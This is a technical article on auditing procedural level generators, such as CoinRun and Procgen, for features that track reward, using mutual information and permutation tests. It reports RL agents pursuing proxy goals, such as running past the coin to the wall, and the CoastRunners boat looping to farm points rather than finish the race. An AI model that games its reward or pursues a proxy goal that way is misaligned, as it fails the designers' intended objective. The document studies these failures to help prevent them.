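# Auditing procedural environment generators for features correlated with reward

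## Level generators, rewards and the coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game that researchers at OpenAI built for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Another program, the level generator, creates the levels and always puts the coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for getting the coin, so it can earn the maximum reward by learning either to get the coin or to run right, and its rewards in training don't show which it has learned. Auditing a level generator means looking for correlations like this between the reward and some feature of the levels that the designer never meant to reward, preferably before anyone trains an agent on them.

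### How the game works

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game CoinRun. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, with obstacles, some of them moving, between it and the coin. Touching an obstacle kills the character. An episode is one attempt at a level, and it ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. At each step the agent receives a 64-by-64-pixel image centred on the character and picks an action. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it sees into actions. Here the policy is a neural network, which training adjusts so that the agent earns more reward.

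What it earns at a single step is the reward: a fixed positive amount for the coin and zero for everything else. What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode with later rewards counting for less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the expected return of a policy π in a level θ, under a reward function R, as

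$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here s is the state of the game, a is the action, and the expectation averages over any randomness in the start, the agent's choices and the game's response. The discount factor γ is a little below 1. Cobbe and colleagues set it to 0.999 for CoinRun, where a good agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. If the coin is worth 10 points, reaching it at step 50 gives a return of about 9.5, and reaching it at step 500 gives about 6.1, so the agent has some incentive to hurry. Standard methods maximize the average of V over all the levels an agent might meet in training.

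CoinRun's levels come from a generator, a program that turns a seed into a level. A seed is a number that fixes all the generator's random choices, so the same seed always gives the same level. CoinRun has 2³² seeds, or about four billion. The generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. Quantities like these, which the generator sets or samples as it builds a level, are called generator parameters.

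### What happens when the coin moves

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 default CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random, reachable spot. The agent still avoided obstacles and got through the level, but it generally ignored the coin. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and continued to the right-hand end. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with the coin in the middle of the level and got the same result.

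An agent that ignores the coin can still often collect it by accident. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent with the default training got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but the baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, so most of the pickups were probably collisions. A character that runs and jumps from one end of the level to the other can easily run into a coin along its route. A pickup rate is evidence of an agent's goal only when compared with a baseline like this.

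This failure is called goal misgeneralization. Koch and colleagues first called it an "objective robustness failure", and a later version of their paper adopted the current term from Shah and colleagues. Koch and colleagues define it as a case where some aspect of the environment changes after training and the agent earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different objective. An agent has an objective in this sense if describing it as pursuing that objective helps to predict its behaviour. This leaves open whether the network represents the objective internally.

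In CoinRun the intended goal, what the designer wants the agent to pursue, is to get the coin. Reaching the end of the level is a proxy goal: pursuing it earns nearly the same reward in training but not elsewhere. The feature behind the proxy, being at the right-hand end, is a confound, which here means any feature that tracks the reward in training without being the intended goal. (Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for a common cause of two variables.)

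Competent pursuit of the wrong goal is easy to confuse with the more familiar failure of plain incompetence, where an agent in a new setting gets stuck, dies or flails about. The later version of the paper by Koch and colleagues includes a test, on a 20-by-20 grid, to show that the two can be separated by measurement. The researchers scripted several kinds of path, including one that went efficiently to where the goal used to be, ignoring where it was now, and one that wandered at random unless it happened to cross a memorized route. They then compared how probable each path was if it came from something seeking a goal and if it came from a "device", a fixed rule from inputs to actions. The probability of coming from a goal-seeker was 0.9999 for the efficient path to the wrong place and 0.07 for the wandering path. The test used only scripted paths on a small grid, and the researchers concede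 that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Still, it gives the distinction a definite meaning, and the CoinRun agent, which dodges saws and enemies all the way to an empty wall, belongs with the efficient path.

The other related problem is a reward function that rewards the wrong thing. The usual example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes. The designers assumed that the game's score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. But the score came from hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing. CoinRun's reward function doesn't have this flaw. It rewards reaching the coin wherever the coin is, so an agent that runs past the coin and waits at the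 far wall until time runs out gets nothing. Koch and colleagues make the same distinction, in which bad behaviour earns a high score when the reward function is wrong and a low score when the problem is goal misgeneralization.

### Why more levels do not help

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, even though the purpose of the game was to make agents generalize. *DiscoGen* (2026) defines procedural generation as creating levels automatically according to rules instead of designing each one by hand. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted it because agents trained on a few fixed levels tend to memorize them. Cobbe and colleagues found that with 100 training levels, one of their agents solved 99% of the levels it had trained on but only 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, both figures were about 98%.

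The same group then built the Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 generated games including CoinRun, the first, to measure how fast agents learn and how well they cope with levels they have never seen. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on those levels and on new ones. In another experiment, they trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels. The agents became competent at the early levels, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. The paper states the hope behind the benchmark, which is that to master any of the games, an agent must learn a policy that is "robust across all axes of variation".

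The paper lists the features that the CoinRun generator varies as the number and types of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and types of obstacles. The coin's position is not on the list. An agent has to cope with every feature the generator varies, but it gets no information about features that stay fixed.

A small calculation makes this plain. Take two policies of equal skill, one that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end. In every level θ that the default generator can produce, the two do the same thing and collect the same coin, so

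$$V^R(\pi_{\text{coin}};\theta)=V^R(\pi_{\text{right}};\theta)$$

If the two policies earn equal returns on every level, their average returns are equal over 500 levels or four billion, so no amount of training data from this generator favours the first policy over the second. Held-out levels do not help either, since they come from the same generator and also have the coin on the right. The agent's 98% on new levels shows that it runs and jumps well, but does not show which goal it learned.

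Maze, another Procgen game, comes close to a controlled experiment on this point. By default, the generator draws a random maze and puts a piece of cheese at a random spot in it. Koch and colleagues changed only the cheese's placement, fixing it in the upper right corner during training. When they restored random placement, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Training on varied mazes had taught it to find its way through unfamiliar ones, but not to seek the cheese.

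Koch and colleagues list variety in the training levels as one condition for an agent to capably pursue a proxy goal. Without enough of it, agents memorize action sequences that fail on new levels, which is ordinary incompetence. The other conditions are that some proxy correlates with the reward in training and that this correlation later breaks. A generator that varies nearly everything but keeps one relevant feature fixed is therefore close to ideal for producing such an agent.

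One could argue that the agent did nothing wrong, because no one could have told from the training levels that the coin was the goal. Koch and colleagues grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to behave otherwise, but reply that this ambiguity is exactly what makes the problem hard. The ambiguity is also a good reason to audit the levels, since examining them can reveal it and changing them can sometimes fix it. The failure became rarer when the researchers placed the coin at random in a small share of training levels.

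### What an audit would do

In outline, an audit of a generator would go like this:

1. List the features to check. These include the generator parameters, such as maze size or coin position, and anything one can read off a finished level, such as colours and the distances between objects.
2. Sample a large number of levels and record the features of each, together with where the reward lies. Some features, such as the length of an episode, exist only once an agent plays, so for those one records episodes as well.
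3. Measure how much each feature reveals about the reward, and list separately the features that had the same value in every level.
4. For each suspicious feature, build levels in which it parts company with the intended goal. Use them to test a trained agent, or add them to the training levels.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published this whole procedure as applied to a level generator, although different people have developed its parts for different purposes.

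Researchers already audit generators. In *TRON*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) checked 520 programs that generate visual puzzles for training AI models, sampling 16 puzzles from each. They tested whether the puzzles rendered properly, whether the automatic marking accepted right answers and rejected a wrong one, whether the puzzles differed enough from one another, and whether the supposedly harder ones were harder. An untrained model's pass rate fell from 72.8% at the lowest difficulty to 41.3% at the highest. They rewrote the 18 programs that fell short on quality. The audit is thorough and would catch a generator whose answers hardly vary, but it would miss one in which, say, the correct answer tends to go with a particular colour, because none of the checks relates a feature of the picture to the answer. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited 147 training environments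 for language models for other faults, mainly leaked answers, broken tasks and constant answers that score well.

The statistics for the third step have also been used before in this setting. *DRED* (2024) estimated mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, on the Procgen games. It compared the identity of the level with the activity inside the agent's network, which measures memorization and does not involve reward. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with their observations masked out to find the score an agent can get in each Procgen game without seeing it.

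The closest thing to a complete audit is Xin's *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026), which examined 700,000 multiple-choice questions for training language models by reinforcement learning. In each question, the correct option is a passage from a real document, and a language model wrote all the wrong ones. A model in training could learn to spot human prose instead of working out the answer. Xin first trained a classifier to tell real passages from generated ones using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words. It scored 0.562 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so these features were only weakly correlated with the correct answer. Xin then trained one model on the original questions and another on a version in which rewriting had removed the difference in style. When offered a wrong option in the original machine-written style, the first model lost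 2.1 percentage points of accuracy and the second lost 2.7, so there was no sign that the first had learned to use the cue.

The design is right because it tests separately whether a correlation is detectable and whether training exploits it. The negative result deserves less weight. Xin trained each model once, for only 60 steps, and the models answered 28% and 30% of the unmodified questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25%. They had learned so little of the task that they probably had little chance to learn a shortcut.

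## Measuring dependence between features and reward

To measure the dependence between each feature and the reward, an auditor first puts the sampled levels into a table with one row per observation, a column for the reward, and a column for each feature. Before calculating anything, the auditor has to decide what counts as an observation and which kind of reward to record. A poor choice can hide the fault completely. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always on the right, but a table that looks sensible can fail to show this.

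### Filling in the columns

Generator parameters are the easiest columns to fill if the generator reports them, but Procgen shows users only a level number. In Leaper, where the agent crosses lanes of traffic and then a river, users can't read or set the number of lanes without changing the source code. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) is a modified version of the benchmark that lets users set more than 200 parameters across the 16 games and log the values used in each episode. The logging call takes about a fifth as long as one step of the game and runs only once per episode, so it adds almost no running time.

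Features that an auditor reads off the finished level, such as distances and colours, take more work. Cobbe and colleagues' descriptions of their generators suggest some candidates. In Climber, where the agent climbs platforms and collects stars, the generator puts a star near each platform with a fixed probability, except that the last platform always has one. Whether a platform is the last one isn't a generator parameter, but it belongs in the table because it predicts where stars are. Features of a trajectory, such as the number of jumps, reflect the agent's habits as well as the levels.

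### Choosing the rows and the reward

Using one row per level gives every level equal weight, while using one row per time step weights each level by how long the agent spends in it. If half the levels take 50 steps and half take 500, then 91% of the time-step rows come from the long levels, and a correlation that exists only in the short levels nearly disappears.

*Implicit Curriculum in Procgen Made Explicit* (Tan et al., 2024) shows this weighting in practice. In Ninja, a game of jumping between ledges, the chance of drawing each combination of parameters stayed constant, but hard combinations supplied most of the time steps for most of training because episodes differ in length. Both weightings are valid, since level rows describe the generator and time-step rows are closer to the data that the learning algorithm uses. The researchers logged the score, episode length and number of time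 steps for each combination of parameters in nine games. These logs are nearly an audit table, but the researchers used them to find the order in which agents master easy and hard levels and did not look for confounds.

The reward column has at least as much effect on what a dependence means:

| One row per | Reward column | Meaning of a dependence |
|---|---|---|
| level | best achievable return | Levels with this feature are worth more, or less, to a perfect player |
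| episode | return earned | This agent does better, or worse, on levels with this feature |
| time step | reward at that step | The feature tends to be present when the reward arrives |
| time step | discounted reward still to come | The feature tends to be present when the reward is near |

A table with one row per level and the best achievable return in the last column fails on CoinRun. An agent can earn at most 10 points in CoinRun, Leaper or Maze, and Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of levels are solvable. The return is therefore 10 for nearly every level, which leaves almost no variation for any feature to explain. If the auditor discounts later rewards, the returns do vary, but mainly because distant coins are worth a little less.

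In other games the best achievable return varies but is hard to determine. Cobbe and colleagues could work out a maximum directly for 11 of the 16 games. For three more, they generated many levels and averaged the best achievable reward. For the last two, StarPilot and FruitBot, they instead used the score of an agent trained for 8 billion time steps.

If an auditor records one row per time step, with the reward at that step, CoinRun's problem is obvious because the reward arrives only when the character is at the right-hand end. An auditor can get the same result without an agent by dividing each level into squares and recording whether each one contains the reward. Koch and colleagues experimented with a version of Maze in which the cheese is always in the upper right corner. If each level has 100 open squares, it supplies 100 rows, one of them with a reward, and the column "upper right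 corner" matches the reward column exactly. If the generator places the cheese at random, the corner contains it one time in 100, like any other open square.

The reward still to come gives a fuller column than the reward at a step, which is zero in nearly every row. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, built one from Procgen episodes by adding up the discounted rewards from time step t to the last step T:

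$$v_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k$$

In a successful CoinRun episode this is positive at every step and rises as the coin gets closer. But anything else that rises steadily during an episode will correlate with it.

Each row of data can also represent an agent. *Policy Information Capacity* compares the difficulty of tasks by measuring the dependence between a policy's parameters and its return. The paper is motivated by the view that researchers often neglect to analyze the environments themselves.

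### Correlation and mutual information

The most familiar measure of dependence is the correlation coefficient,

$$\rho(X,R)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[XR]-\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_R}$$

where X is the feature, R is the reward and σ is a standard deviation. It runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely the points follow a straight line.

Mutual information covers dependence of any shape. It builds on entropy, which measures uncertainty:

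$$H(R)=-\sum_r p(r)\log_2 p(r)$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy H(R|X) is the uncertainty about R that remains, on average, once one knows X. The mutual information is the difference:

$$I(X;R)=H(R)-H(R\mid X)=\sum_{x,r}p(x,r)\log_2\frac{p(x,r)}{p(x)\,p(r)}$$

The mutual information is zero only if X and R are independent. With natural logarithms instead of base 2, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

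A bug in Procgen gives a realistic case to calculate. In Jumper, a rabbit looks for a carrot among platforms. According to the *C-Procgen* documentation by zxtan98, the generator sometimes starts the rabbit on top of an obstacle or the carrot, and as a result about 7% of levels end after a single action, nearly always with no reward. Suppose that an auditor records 1,000 episodes, that 70 of them have a bad start and all of those fail, and that the agent reaches the carrot in 80% of the rest:

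| | Carrot | No carrot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad start | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Normal start | 744 | 186 | 930 |
| Total | 744 | 256 | 1,000 |

The calculation then has four steps:

1. Find the uncertainty about the outcome. The agent succeeds in 74.4% of episodes, so H(R) = −0.744 log₂ 0.744 − 0.256 log₂ 0.256 = 0.8207 bits.
2. Find the uncertainty within each row of the table. After a bad start it is 0, since failure is certain. After a normal start the odds are 80 to 20, which gives 0.7219 bits.
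3. Average these according to how common each start is: 0.07 × 0 + 0.93 × 0.7219 = 0.6714 bits.
4. Subtract: 0.8207 − 0.6714 = 0.1493 bits.

Knowing how the level starts removes about 18% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and the correlation is −0.47. This dependence between a feature of the level and the reward is real, but it can't lead to a proxy goal because the rabbit can't control where it starts. A high number is only a reason to look at a feature more closely.

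The percentage is often more useful than the number of bits. The maximum of mutual information depends on the entropies of the variables, which *A Mutual Information Approach to Calculating Nonlinearity* (2015) lists as a drawback. In the Maze example, one square in 100 has the cheese, so H(R) is only 0.081 bits. The corner predicts the cheese perfectly, but its score of 0.081 bits is about half that of the bad start in Jumper. Dividing by H(R) ranks them correctly, with the corner at 100% and the bad start at 18%.

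### Two cases that a simple check would miss

Correlation measures only linear dependence, so it can miss a feature that completely determines the reward. Suppose a level has three rooms, and the agent's position X is −1 (left), 0 (middle) or 1 (right) with equal probability. The reward R is 1 in either side room and 0 in the middle. The average of X is 0, and the average of X times R is (−1 + 0 + 1)/3, which is also 0, so the correlation is 0. But X determines R, so their mutual information equals the entropy of R, which is 0.918 bits because R is 1 two-thirds of the time.

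The mutual information also depends on how the auditor groups the values. If the table only records whether the agent is in the left room, the middle and right rooms merge into one group. This group holds two-thirds of the rows, and half of them have reward, so the mutual information drops to 0.918 − 0.667 = 0.252 bits. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) notes that the mutual information of two continuous variables is the highest value that any grouping into bins can give. Coarse bins can therefore hide a dependence but can't create one.

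Garcin and colleagues avoid bins by using a nearest-neighbour method, which works as follows when the reward takes a few distinct values. For each row, the method finds the distance along the feature to the nearest few rows with the same reward, then counts all the rows within that distance. If nearly all of those rows have the same reward, the feature and the reward depend on each other.

In the second case, two features A and B are independent fair bits, and the reward is their exclusive or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The reward equals B when A is 0 and the opposite of B when A is 1, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of A. A alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about the reward, and by the same argument so does B. Together they determine the reward, so the pair carries 1 bit. An auditor who checks each feature separately will miss this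 dependence.

This pattern also occurs in environments such as Plunder, where the agent fires cannonballs at ships and a target in the corner of the screen shows the enemy's colour. Hitting an enemy ship earns a reward, and hitting a friendly one costs time. If there were only two colours, each equally likely for any ship and for the target, the ship's colour and the target's colour would each carry 0 bits of information about whether to fire, but together they would carry 1 bit. Matching the two colours is the intended goal in Plunder, but a confound could have the same form. Finding such a confound requires testing features in pairs.

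### Telling a dependence from chance

In a finite sample, mutual information is almost never exactly zero, even for features that have nothing to do with the reward, because the counts never balance perfectly. For a feature with a possible values and a reward with b possible values, the average error over N independent rows is roughly

$$\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

With ten feature values, a yes-or-no reward and 200 levels, the estimate averages about 0.032 bits even for a feature that is independent of the reward. The extreme case is a column with a different value in every row, such as the level's seed. Within the sample, the seed determines the reward perfectly, so the estimate equals H(R), although knowing one level's seed doesn't help predict the reward on the next.

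A permutation test deals with this:

1. Calculate the mutual information between the feature and the reward.
2. Shuffle the reward column at random. Each column keeps the same values, but any connection between them is gone.
3. Calculate the mutual information again, and repeat the shuffling 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles that gave at least as high a value as the real data, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value, the chance of seeing a dependence this strong if there is none.

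For the seed column, every shuffle gives the same inflated value as the real data, so the p-value is 1 and the test does not flag the column.

The permutation test works only if the auditor shuffles units that were sampled independently. Suppose the background colour stays the same for a whole episode. Two hundred episodes of 300 time steps then give 60,000 rows but only 200 independent draws of the colour. Shuffling individual rows treats all 60,000 as independent, which will make noise look like a strong result, so the auditor should shuffle the colours between whole episodes instead.

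Testing more features also produces more false alarms. An auditor who tests 50 irrelevant features at the usual 5% level can expect 2.5 false alarms, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests and require a p-value of 0.001 or less for each feature, which is the lowest value that 999 shuffles can produce. Auditors of generators can also make more data, which most statisticians can't, so a better option is to sample a second batch of levels and retest only the features that looked suspicious in the first. If the retest also uses the 5% level, about 0.1 of the 2.5 false alarms would survive on average.

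Testing pairs is much harder. Fifty features make 1,225 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level gives about 61 false alarms. The 19,600 groups of three give 980. Checking every possible exclusive-or is therefore rarely realistic, and it makes more sense to test the pairs a designer has some reason to suspect.

In a very large sample, such as a million levels, almost any dependence is statistically significant, including ones far too weak for an agent to gain from. An audit therefore needs both a p-value, to judge whether a dependence is likely to be real, and an estimate of its size in bits.

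### Features that move together

Generator parameters often depend on one another. Cobbe and colleagues mention that Leaper's generator chooses positively correlated numbers of road lanes and water lanes. Tan and colleagues found that in easy mode the two numbers are always equal, with zero, one, two or three lanes of each kind equally likely.

Suppose an agent can cross any amount of traffic but can cross a river only if it has at most one lane of logs. Its success depends only on the number of log lanes. In easy mode, though, the number of road lanes predicts success equally well. Each feature has 1 bit of mutual information with success, so an auditor who checks one feature at a time would report both.

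The remedy is conditional mutual information, which measures what X reveals about the reward once one already knows a third variable, Z:

$$I(X;R\mid Z)=H(R\mid Z)-H(R\mid X,Z)$$

It is zero exactly when X and R are independent for every fixed value of Z. For the imaginary Leaper agent, the values in bits are:

| | Easy mode (4 combinations) | All 16 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Road lanes and success | 1 | 0 |
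| Water lanes and success | 1 | 1 |
| Road lanes and success, given water lanes | 0 | 0 |
| Water lanes and success, given road lanes | 0 | 1 |

In the easy-mode column, conditioning doesn't help. Each parameter looks useless given the other, because no levels change one while keeping the other the same. No amount of data from that generator can show which one matters, but data from all 16 combinations clearly can. Tan and colleagues trained agents on all 16, and also on a set with six extra combinations, and in both cases the agents learned the hardest levels sooner. They were studying learning speed, but an auditor needs the wider set too. Ninja has the same problem as Leaper, since its easy mode always pairs wider gaps with a higher chance of bombs (0, 25% or 50%). Either the gaps or the bombs could cause a low score on levels with wide gaps.

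Conditioning can separate the effects of two features that usually, but not always, agree. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) sets up such a case. In each of its tasks, the agent controls one of two versions of a simulated body, for example a narrow cart with a long pole or a wide cart with a short one, and each version needs different movements. The first version is blue 95% of the time and green otherwise, while the second is green 95% of the time and blue otherwise. The version and the colour share 0.714 bits. Suppose an agent succeeds with the first version and fails with the second, whatever the colour. Colour then shares 0.714 bits with success, but 0 bits once we condition on the version. The version shares 1 bit with success, and still shares 0.286 bits once we condition on the colour,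 which shows that success depends on the version rather than the colour.

However, this answer depends on only a few episodes. In a sample of 200, about 10 would have the unusual colour, and without them the two features would be indistinguishable.

Dunion and colleagues aimed to train better agents rather than audit a generator. Earlier methods tried to make an agent's internal features independent of one another, which can't work if the properties they represent are correlated in the training data. If size and colour are correlated, for example, they end up merged in one feature, and a new colour then disrupts the agent's estimate of size. Dunion and colleagues instead trained the network to make its features conditionally independent, given the previous value of one feature and the last action. When they reversed the colours, the average return before further training was 77% higher than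 with the same algorithm without this addition. This is evidence that correlated colours can impair agents and that conditioning helps. It isn't evidence that an audit would have found the problem, because their measure relates the network's features to each other and doesn't involve reward.

An auditor can borrow a shuffling method from Dunion and colleagues. An ordinary permutation test would break the link between the feature X and the conditioning variable Z, as well as the link between X and the reward. Dunion and colleagues instead find, for each row, the other rows with the most similar values of Z, and shuffle X only among those. If Z is the number of water lanes, the auditor shuffles the road-lane values only among levels with the same number of water lanes. This shuffle removes only the dependence between road lanes and reward that the number of water lanes can't explain.

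Hachiya and Sugiyama (2010), in *New Feature Selection Method for Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to an audit. They used conditional mutual information between states and sequences of returns to choose which features of a complicated environment an agent should attend to, and tested the method on simulated robot navigation. An auditor would make a similar measurement to flag features that the designer did not mean to reward, but Hachiya and Sugiyama used it to keep any feature that strongly predicts return, intended or not.

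Conditioning on an extra variable can create a dependence that wasn't there. In the exclusive-or example, A and B are independent, but they always differ in levels with a reward, so given the reward they share 1 bit. An auditor who keeps only failed episodes can create the same problem. Suppose traffic and water are separate dangers in Leaper and the generator chooses the two numbers of lanes independently. Failed levels with few road lanes will then tend to have many water lanes, because something must have stopped the agent. Dunion and colleagues describe a similar problem in their setting, where an agent's action depends on several features at once, so conditioning on past actions alone would link unrelated features.

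### Exceptions that the sample missed

An auditor may find that a feature agrees with the intended goal in every sampled level, for example that the coin was at the right-hand end in all 200. The generator might still occasionally put the coin somewhere else. Such a level is a distinguishing level, meaning that pursuing the proxy goal in it reduces reward under the intended goal. The exception rate, α, is the share of training levels that are distinguishing.

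The chance that n independently sampled levels include no distinguishing level is (1 − α)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on α, one sets this to 0.05 and solves:

$$\alpha = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 200 levels contain no exception, the exception rate could still be as high as 1.5%. With 500 levels, the upper bound falls to 0.6%, and bringing it below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 200 levels in Procgen's easy mode and 500 in its hard mode.

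If an agent trains on exactly the 200 levels that the auditor examined, this uncertainty disappears, because the auditor knows that none of them are distinguishing levels. But if the agent trains on 100,000 levels from the same generator, as the CoinRun agent of Koch and colleagues did, a sample of 200 with no distinguishing levels is compatible with about 1,500 of them in training. The auditor then can't tell whether the agent will ever see evidence against the proxy goal.

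McAllester and Stratos use the same arithmetic to show that N samples will miss an event of probability 1/N at least a quarter of the time, and about 37% of the time when N is large. They then prove a limit on how much mutual information anyone can be confident of having found.

### What the limit means for images

Imagine a method that takes N samples of two variables and returns a number that is, with 99% confidence, no higher than their true mutual information, whatever distribution the samples came from. McAllester and Stratos prove that for N of at least 50, the number will, with probability at least 0.96, be no higher than

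$$2\ln N+5\ \text{nats}$$

however large the true value is. With a million samples that is about 47 bits. To certify 100 bits would take some 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019), which proves a version of the result, puts it more simply: the sample size has to grow exponentially with the mutual information.

The reason is a version of the birthday problem. If a source has many more than N² equally likely values, a sample of N will probably contain no repeats. The sample then looks the same whether the source has a modest multiple of N² values or infinitely many. With a modest multiple of N² values, the source's entropy is only a little above 2 ln N nats, and the mutual information of two variables can't exceed the entropy of either. A method that must be right for every source therefore has to allow for the possibility that the source is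 the smaller one.

MINE, a well-known method for estimating mutual information with a neural network, was published with a theorem that seemed to guarantee accurate estimates from a manageable number of samples. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof. The error matters for anyone who plans to use a neural network to estimate mutual information between images.

The limit isn't a problem, though, when an audit compares images with a yes-or-no reward. A 64-by-64-pixel image can hold thousands of bits, but the reward has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so an image can't carry more than 1 bit about it. The limit for 50 samples is 18 bits. It starts to matter when both variables are complicated, for instance if an auditor wants to know how much one frame reveals about the next, or how much of a level's full layout is visible in an image.

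Counting works no better for images than it does for seeds, because practically every image is different. The usual solution is to train a classifier to predict the reward from the image and then test it on new levels. Its average log loss on those levels, in bits, tends to overestimate H(R|X), because no classifier can, on average, beat the best possible prediction. H(R) minus the loss therefore tends to underestimate the mutual information. If half the images go with a reward, H(R) is 1 bit, so a loss of 0.7 bits means the image carries roughly 0.3 bits or more of information about the reward. McAllester and Stratos recommend an estimator of this type. In general it can err in either direction, because it uses a model to estimate both entropies, but with a yes-or-no reward H(R) can be estimated directly from the counts.

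A classifier that does no better than chance is weaker evidence, because the image may carry no information or the classifier may be too simple to find it. Xin trained a classifier to spot human-written answers from only five surface statistics, so its low score does not show what a model could learn from the full text.

The test frames have to come from levels that are not in the training data. If frames from one level appear in both sets, the classifier can identify the level and predict the outcome it memorized. Garcin and colleagues found that networks do learn features that help identify the level. When they gave a standard Procgen agent separate networks for choosing actions and predicting future reward, the reward-predicting network's features carried 35% more information about which level the agent was in than the features of a single shared network, and the action-choosing network's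 features carried 20% less.

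## Features that never vary

These measures all compare rows that differ in some feature, so they cannot detect a feature that is the same in every row. For example, the coin in CoinRun's default levels is always at the right-hand end. If an auditor sampled a million of these levels and measured how much the coin being at the right-hand end reveals about the reward, the result would be zero, even though this is the best-known confound in any level generator.

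### Why a constant feature scores zero

The zero follows from a limit on mutual information, which Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, a set of university lecture notes, proves in a line or two. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can swap the feature and the reward in its definition:

$$I(X;R)=H(X)-H(X\mid R)\le H(X)$$

The inequality holds because a conditional entropy is never negative. For CoinRun, the argument then goes as follows:

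1. The mutual information between a feature and the reward is at most the entropy of the feature.
2. A feature with only one value has an entropy of zero.
3. "The coin is at the right-hand end" is true of every default CoinRun level.
4. Its mutual information with the reward is therefore zero, however many levels the auditor samples and however they define the reward.

Other tests also fail on a constant feature. The correlation coefficient is undefined because its formula divides by the feature's standard deviation, which is zero, so a statistics program may return an error or leave the column out. In a permutation test, every shuffle gives zero, the same as the real data, so the p-value is 1. Testing features in pairs, which works for an exclusive-or, fails here because a constant feature adds no information to the other feature.

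The score can also rise when the generator improves. If the generator put the coin somewhere else in 2% of levels, the feature would have an entropy of 0.14 bits and could score anything up to that. The audit could then show more dependence than it does for the default generator, even though the agent would now have some evidence that the coin matters, and the default generator gives it none.

Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, pointed out that if everyone in a population is exposed to a cause of disease, studies that compare sick people with healthy ones will not detect it. They will only find what makes some people more susceptible. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, lung cancer would look like a genetic disease. An audit of CoinRun levels would likewise miss the coin's position because it never varies. The audit would only find that long levels are worth slightly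 less than short ones after discounting.

A simple precaution is to print each feature's entropy next to its score. A feature that has 1 bit of entropy and shares 0 bits with the reward is independent of the reward, but the audit hasn't tested a feature whose entropy is 0.

### What changes with time steps

If the data has one row per time step, the agent's position varies even though the coin's doesn't. Suppose a level has 100 columns, the coin is always in the last one, and the agent moves one column to the right at each step. Each episode then lasts 100 steps, with a reward at the last step. A thousand episodes give 100,000 rows, of which 1,000 have a reward.

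Consider two features, "the agent touches the coin" and "the agent is in the last column". Both are true in the 1,000 rows with a reward and false in the other 99,000. Each has a correlation of 1 with the reward and accounts for all 0.081 bits of its entropy, just as the upper right corner did in the Maze example. If the coin were instead equally likely to be in any column, and the episode ended when the agent reached it, the two features would score very differently:

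| Share of the reward's entropy that the feature explains | Coin always in the last column | Coin in a random column |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touches the coin | 100% | 100% |
| The agent is in the last column | 100% | 0.8% |

So the time-step table does reveal a problem, since a feature that the designer never meant to reward predicts the reward perfectly. But it can't show which of the two features was intended, because their columns are identical and any statistic has the same value for both. Conditioning fails as well, for the same reason as in Leaper's easy mode.

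In *CoinRun*, Armstrong and colleagues treat the two goals as two reward functions that give the same rewards on the default levels. To separate them, they let an agent explore 50 levels in which the coin had moved, without reward. Their algorithm then produced two candidate reward functions, one for each goal. Choosing between them takes one bit of information, which a person can supply by comparing two pictures. With the coin version chosen and more training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the agent with default training. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is hard to build on, but beyond the default levels, it needed levels with the coin elsewhere and someone who knew what the designer wanted.

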